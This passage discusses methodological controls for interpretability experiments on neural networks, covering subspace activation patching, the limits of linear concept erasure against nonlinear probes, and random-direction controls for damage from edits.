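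The control is to patch the direction's two components, c and d, separately. Patching c alone has no effect because the later layers don't use it, and patching d alone has no effect because it is 0 in both prompts. If the output changes only when both are patched together, the experiment hasn't shown that the model uses the direction on ordinary inputs. Another useful check is whether the edited activations resemble any that the model produces by itself, and (0, 1) does not. Makelov and colleagues argue that a claim about a subspace needs evidence beyond the change in output, though they don't reject patching in general.

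Linear erasure can also miss information that the network stores in a nonlinear form. After the 35 rounds that reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 49.3%, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small neural network on the same word vectors, and it still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. An experimenter should therefore train nonlinear probes on the erased activations too. Jiang compared linear and nonlinear probes before erasure and found differences of at most 0.75 points at the main layers. Both kinds of probe were already close to perfect, so that comparison can't show what information remains after erasure.

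*Shielded Representations* (2023) describes a method for erasing some nonlinear information. It trains a neural network to predict the property, then uses the network's gradients to move each activation to where the prediction is uncertain. The method can change different activations along different directions. But protection against one nonlinear probe may not extend to another, as in later work by Ravfogel and colleagues that Jiang cites. So if behaviour doesn't change after an erasure, it may be because a nonlinear copy of the information survived.

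A large edit may cause general damage to the model, so the usual control is to remove an equal number of random directions. This can underestimate the damage, because a probe's directions often account for much more of the variance in the activations than random ones do. Jiang matched variance when deleting single directions, but only the number of directions when erasing subspaces. A stricter control would erase random subspaces that contain about as much variance as the original one.

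The experimenter can also test an ability that shouldn't depend on the erased property, such as counting the boxes in the box example. If the edited model still counts them correctly but can no longer identify which one holds the key, general damage is unlikely to explain the failure.
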